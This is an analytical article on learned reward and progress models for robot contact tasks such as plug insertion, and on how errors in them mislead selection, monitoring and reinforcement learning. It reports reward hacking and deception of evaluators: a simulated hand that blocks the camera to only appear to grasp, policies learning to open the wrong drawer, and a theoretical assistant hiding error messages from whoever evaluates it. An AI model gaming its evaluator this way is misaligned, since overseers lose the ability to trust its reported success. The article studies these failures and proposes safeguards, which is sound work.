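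Researchers can narrow this gap by converting real tactile images to look like simulated ones, or by keeping only signals that a simulator reproduces well. In one system that Nazari and colleagues describe, each sensor outputs only whether it is touching something and one of three values for the sideways force. A policy trained in simulation with these signals worked on a real hand without further training. Such coarse signals may be enough to keep an object from falling, but they don't show how hard the robot is pressing.

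Some robots may not need a tactile sensor. On two of their insertion tasks, Chen and colleagues replaced the fingertip readings with those of a wrist force/torque sensor, and then with the electric currents in the arm's joints. Success was 93.3% with touch, 90.0% with the wrist sensor and 88.3% with joint currents, a difference of only two or three trials out of 60. Many robots already measure joint current, so it is an attractive reward signal too, although these experiments used it only as an input to the policy.

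## How much error each use of a progress score can bear

A progress score will sometimes be wrong about contact, whatever sensors it uses. The same error can waste one attempt, put a bad clip into a training set, leave a robot pushing on a jammed part, or teach a policy to fail in a way that looks like success.

### Selecting, filtering and monitoring

When a robot scores ten candidate plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, an error common to all ten doesn't change which plan it picks. For example, overrating every plug by 0.2 leaves their order the same. An error matters only if it ranks a bad plan above a good one, and then the robot wastes one attempt.

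That risk grows with the number of candidates, because picking the highest score favors overrated plans. Suppose 2% of plans would leave the plug unlatched but outscore every good plan. The chance of getting at least one such plan is 18% with ten candidates and 87% with 100. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which a poorly matched model for choosing actions cut a policy's success on adversarial instructions in simulation to under a fifth.

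In filtering, a contact error puts a mislabelled clip into the training data. If 10 of 100 selected clips end with an unlatched plug, a policy that imitates them learns from a bad ending a tenth of the time. The damage is roughly proportional to the share of mislabelled clips, at least for one round. It can build up if the same score filters the new policy's recordings for the next round.

Filtering also doesn't require a model to detect every setback. RoboReward missed most setbacks on RRM-Bench-1K, but full successes were about twice as common among the 10% of executions with its highest final scores as in a random selection.

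Monitoring tolerates less error, because the warning has to come in time and the two kinds of error have different costs. Suppose a missed jam breaks a part worth 50 units and a needless stop costs 1 unit. If p is the probability of a jam, stopping has the lower expected cost when 50p > 1 − p, or when p is above about 2%. The monitor therefore needs accurate probabilities near 2%, and ranking attempts correctly is not enough.

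SAFE, a failure detector that Liang and colleagues describe, reads the internal features of the policy that controls the robot. It raises an alarm when its failure score crosses a threshold calibrated on successful runs. This threshold limits false alarms but gives no guarantee about missed failures. If a jam produces the same features as a normal insertion, SAFE can't detect it.

Reward shaping is the use most vulnerable to errors in the score, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, explores around it, and repeats this thousands of times. A state that the score overrates may therefore become common by the end of training, even if it was rare at first.

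### A hypothetical peg on the rim

Suppose a peg resting on the rim of a hole scores 0.8. At every step, the software multiplies the score by 0.175 and adds the result to the reward. The episode ends on success or after 150 steps. Wu and colleagues used the 0.175 weight for TaRL in peg insertion, but the other numbers are invented.

Resting earns 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.14 per step, or 21 points over 150 steps. Inserting the peg ends the episode and stops this income. Without discounting, and ignoring the score at the moment of success, the totals are:

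| Behaviour | Score added, success worth 10 | Score added, success worth 30 | Change in score, success worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert at once | 10 | 30 | 9.86 |
| Never insert | 21 | 21 | −0.14 |
| Rest for 149 steps, then insert | 30.86 | 50.86 | 9.86 |

With a success reward of 10, never inserting yields more total reward than inserting at once. A success reward above 21 reverses that order, but waiting until the last moment to insert still yields the most. The threshold is higher when insertion is risky. If half of all pushes fail and a failed push ends the episode with no reward, the success reward must exceed 42 for trying at once to beat never inserting.

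Discounting penalizes delay. With γ = 0.99, resting the peg on the rim for one more step earns 0.14 but reduces the value of success by 1%, so inserting at once is best only if success is worth more than 14. Another option is to let the episode continue after success, so that a seated peg scoring 1.0 earns 0.175 per step, more than a peg on the rim. This works only if the score differs between a seated peg and one on the rim.

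The last column of the table uses potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues analysed in 1999. Robo-Dopamine's reward uses it too. It rewards only the discounted change in score, here multiplied by 0.175. With γ = 0.99, each step on the rim now reduces the reward by 0.175 × (0.8 − 0.792), or about 0.0014. If the software sets the score to zero whenever an episode ends, for any reason, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −0.175 times the starting score. For a peg that starts on the rim, that is −0.14 whatever the robot does. The shaping therefore can't change which policy is best, and any discounting favours inserting the peg at once.

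This removes the incentive to wait, but it doesn't correct the score. If a plug scores 0.95 both before and after its latch closes, the change is zero, and the policy gets no guidance for closing the latch. The guarantee also covers only the best policy, and training may stop far short of that. Suppose the peg must come off the rim before it can enter the hole, and its score falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as it lifts. The immediate penalty of about 0.035 may steer a policy that has never succeeded away from lifting the peg. And if a camera is also used to judge when the task is done, the best policy is still the one that passes that check.

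### The hand that only appeared to grasp

A 2017 case shows how a policy can exploit what a camera leaves out. In the method described in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. The software fits a reward function to their choices and trains the agent on it. As the agent improves, the software shows people the pairs for which its predictions are most uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reports that people had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

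In one simulated task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People preferred those clips, so training reinforced the behaviour. Continued human feedback didn't prevent this, because the people saw the same misleading view.

The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. This worked because the missing information was geometric, but lines in an image could not show force.

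### When success and failure rise together

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, measured what happens when policies train against current reward models. They told a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. If the robot opened the upper drawer further and left the task undone, they counted it as a wrong-object failure. They determined the true outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received.

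The starting policy had learned from demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 attempts and one fixed reward, with three to five runs per reward. The table shows the average change over 512 test scenes, in percentage points.

| Reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
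| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All four rewards appeared to work when judged only by success rate. The problem also appeared on a real robot, with 120 trials for each reward. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%, and the policies trained on true completion in 10.0%. The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups has a wide 95% interval, from about 4 to 25 points.

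Robometer had also passed the usual accuracy test. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to reject because the robot had made little progress. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely above chance.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. Training often penalises a policy for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If all attempts of one kind get the same score, the ideal outcome of such training is

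new share ∝ old share × exp(score / β)

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. With weak optimisation, any outcome that scores above the average of the attempts it competes with becomes more common. It doesn't have to outscore success.

The same formula shows what could happen to a plug. These numbers are hypothetical, with β = 0.5:

| Outcome | Score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
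| Latched | 0.95 | 20% | 39% |
| Fully pushed in, not latched | 0.90 | 20% | 35% |
| Never reached the port | 0.20 | 60% | 26% |

The success rate nearly doubles, but so does the rate of plugs that are pushed fully in without latching, a failure that looks like success. Much stronger optimisation would eventually favour the latched plugs, because they score slightly higher. If the two outcomes had identical scores, training would never change their ratio, and half of the fully pushed-in plugs would stay unlatched.

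Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to predict the results of a second task before training on it. The task was to stack a red cube on a block next to a decoy cube. The policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so stacking the decoy competed directly with stacking the target. In one arrangement, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of 0.67 and target stacks 0.55. Training in that arrangement raised the rate of decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. In the two arrangements they had predicted would be safe, the rate fell from 18% to zero.

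Anyone who compares the video with the instruction can see these failures, and neither task involves a tight fit. The experiment is therefore direct evidence of how policies exploit an overrated outcome, but only indirect evidence about contact. Its test of accuracy still applies readily to contact tasks. A reward model for insertion could appear accurate because it rejects plugs that never reach the port, yet misjudge those that reach it but don't latch.

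Other current models also give credit to behaviour that merely resembles the task. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and a version of GVL that used GPT-5 with human scores for real-robot recordings. The models agreed with people about which of two attempts at the same task was better 72% to 77% of the time for picking and placing. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for reorienting objects and pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools, where guessing would give 50%.

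In a separate recording, two robot hands were supposed to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models' scores kept rising. In the main test, the models may have disagreed with people partly because Tian and colleagues added up the scores over each recording. This favours an attempt that looks nearly finished early on, much as the additive reward favours a peg on the rim.

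### Evaluators that see only part of the state

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of training with an evaluator who doesn't see everything, motivated by human feedback on AI assistants. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages, and the evaluator sees only the log. If the evaluator interprets an empty log too generously, training favours hiding the errors.

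The theory compares an attempt's true value with its apparent value, which is what the evaluator expects it to be worth given the observations. Overestimation is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true one, and underestimation is the reverse. Each is zero when the error goes the other way. Lang and colleagues then define two failures by comparing a trained policy with a truly optimal one:

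- **Deceptive inflation:** the trained policy has a higher average apparent value and more overestimation.
- **Overjustification:** the trained policy has less underestimation but a lower true value, because it gives up something useful in order to look good.

Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. As an example of inflation, suppose a latched plug is worth 1 and an unlatched one 0, but a camera-based model gives 1 to every plug that looks fully inserted. A careful policy latches the plug in 90% of attempts and leaves it visibly crooked in the rest, so its true and apparent values are both 0.9. A hasty policy always makes the plug look inserted but latches it only half the time, so its true value is 0.5, its apparent value is 1, and its average overestimation is 0.5. The hasty policy has the higher apparent value, so training on that value favours it.

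As an example of overjustification, suppose the robot's fingers hide a correctly latched plug, and the model scores it 0.6. The robot can spend time moving its hand away and turning the socket towards the camera. If the extra time lowers the true value from 1 to 0.9 but the clearer view raises the apparent value from 0.6 to 0.9, training favours this display. The display is wasteful only if nobody needs the confirmation. It could be worth the time in a factory that has to verify every connection.

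Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur when the trained policy, which has the highest apparent value, is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not have the highest apparent value. Apparent value minus true value equals overestimation minus underestimation. The trained policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal one, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have more overestimation or less underestimation than the optimal policy.

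Their model makes several assumptions, and a learned visual reward meets only some of them:

| Assumption | Does it hold for a learned visual reward? |
|---|---|
| The evaluator receives only observations | Yes |
| The same state always gives the same observation | Roughly, apart from camera noise and changes in lighting |
| The policy sees the full state | Usually not, though a policy with touch may receive more than the reward does |
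| The evaluator chooses between attempts with a specific kind of randomness, based on beliefs about what it can't see | Not literally, since many models learn from time labels instead of comparisons |
| Training has unlimited comparisons and finds the best policy | No |

The assumptions about beliefs and choices explain how human feedback produces an apparent value. The subtraction works for any score on the same scale as the true value, including one from a neural network. The last assumption is more important in practice, because the theorem describes the highest-scoring policy, which a limited training run may not find. A policy can learn the error without detecting whether the latch has closed, because it only has to push gently and receive the same reward.

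A person can become suspicious of plugs that always look perfect, but a fixed reward model keeps scoring them the same way. Lang and colleagues note that apparent and true value would agree on average if the evaluator knew exactly which policy it was judging and reasoned perfectly about it. A fixed model's scores instead reflect the mix of attempts in its old training data.

### Ways to limit the damage

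The most direct protection is to keep a true task reward alongside the score, as TaRL's experiments did. For a connector, an electrical or mechanical test could supply that reward. The size of the reward matters if the score is added at every step, as the peg example shows. With potential-based shaping, even a small reward for true success makes success the best outcome, although learning from it may be slow.

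Human checks can also be better than a learned reward. *Better reward models for robots* reports real-robot tests in which a policy trained with RoboReward's scores put a toy on a towel in 50% of trials, compared with 75% when a person assigned the rewards. For opening a drawer, the rates were 80% and 90%. A person can judge both outcomes by eye, but would have to pull on the plug to check a latch, because looking alone could repeat the camera's mistake.

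Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward before training by running one batch of attempts with the initial policy, labelling the outcomes and scoring each attempt. If a type of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it competes with, the reward is likely to make that failure more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in their nine studies, and its prediction held in every one. Seven of the nine predictions were made before training. For insertion, the robot could label each attempt by tugging on the plug. But the initial policy must already leave some plugs unlatched, because the check can't reveal a failure that appears only later.

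Their repair doesn't work for contact failures. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction didn't name back in its original place, rendered the images again and rescored them. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no credit. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused trouble, decoy stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. But when a plug is left unlatched, the robot has moved the right object to almost the right place, so there is no other object to put back.

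A reward model could instead abstain when the images don't show enough to judge progress. Filtering software could then discard the clip, and a monitored robot could stop and test the connection. None of the evaluators tested on RRM-Bench-1K can abstain. Liang and colleagues point to two models that account for uncertainty. WARP-RM predicts a range of possible progress values, and RARM ignores uncertain matches. Nobody has tested whether either model's uncertainty increases when the camera misses the decisive evidence.

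Abstention needs particular care in reward shaping, because a policy can exploit it too. Suppose the model abstains whenever the fingers cover the peg. If the software keeps adding the last score to the reward, the robot can reach 0.8, cover the peg and collect 0.14 per step. If the software adds nothing, the policy may learn to keep the peg in view even if its grip is worse, which is overjustification. Potential-based shaping with the last confident score avoids rewarding the robot for hiding the peg, but the robot still needs another signal to learn what to do while the peg is hidden.

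Tian and colleagues also argue that a model given only good examples has little basis for estimating how often it accepts bad ones. When they added examples of failed attempts to GVL's prompt, written descriptions hardly helped, but adding videos improved its agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks. Adding a score for each moment of the failure brought gains of about 10%, even in pouring and tool use.

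Refitting the reward on the policy's own failures extends this idea, because training has made those states common. Luo and colleagues trained a success detector on the simulator's outcome labels for the drawer task. Policies trained with it succeeded more often, and they did not open the wrong drawer any more often. The wrong drawer was visible, so the detector could learn to reject it.

Refitting is much less effective when a latched and an unlatched plug produce identical images. It lowers their shared score, but latching the plug still doesn't raise it. Lang and colleagues find a similar limit for human feedback. Even when the software has an exact model of what the evaluator can see, it may learn only the average value of two outcomes that look the same. To distinguish latched from unlatched plugs, the refitted model needs another input, such as gripper height or touch, and labels from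 a test that detects whether the latch has closed.
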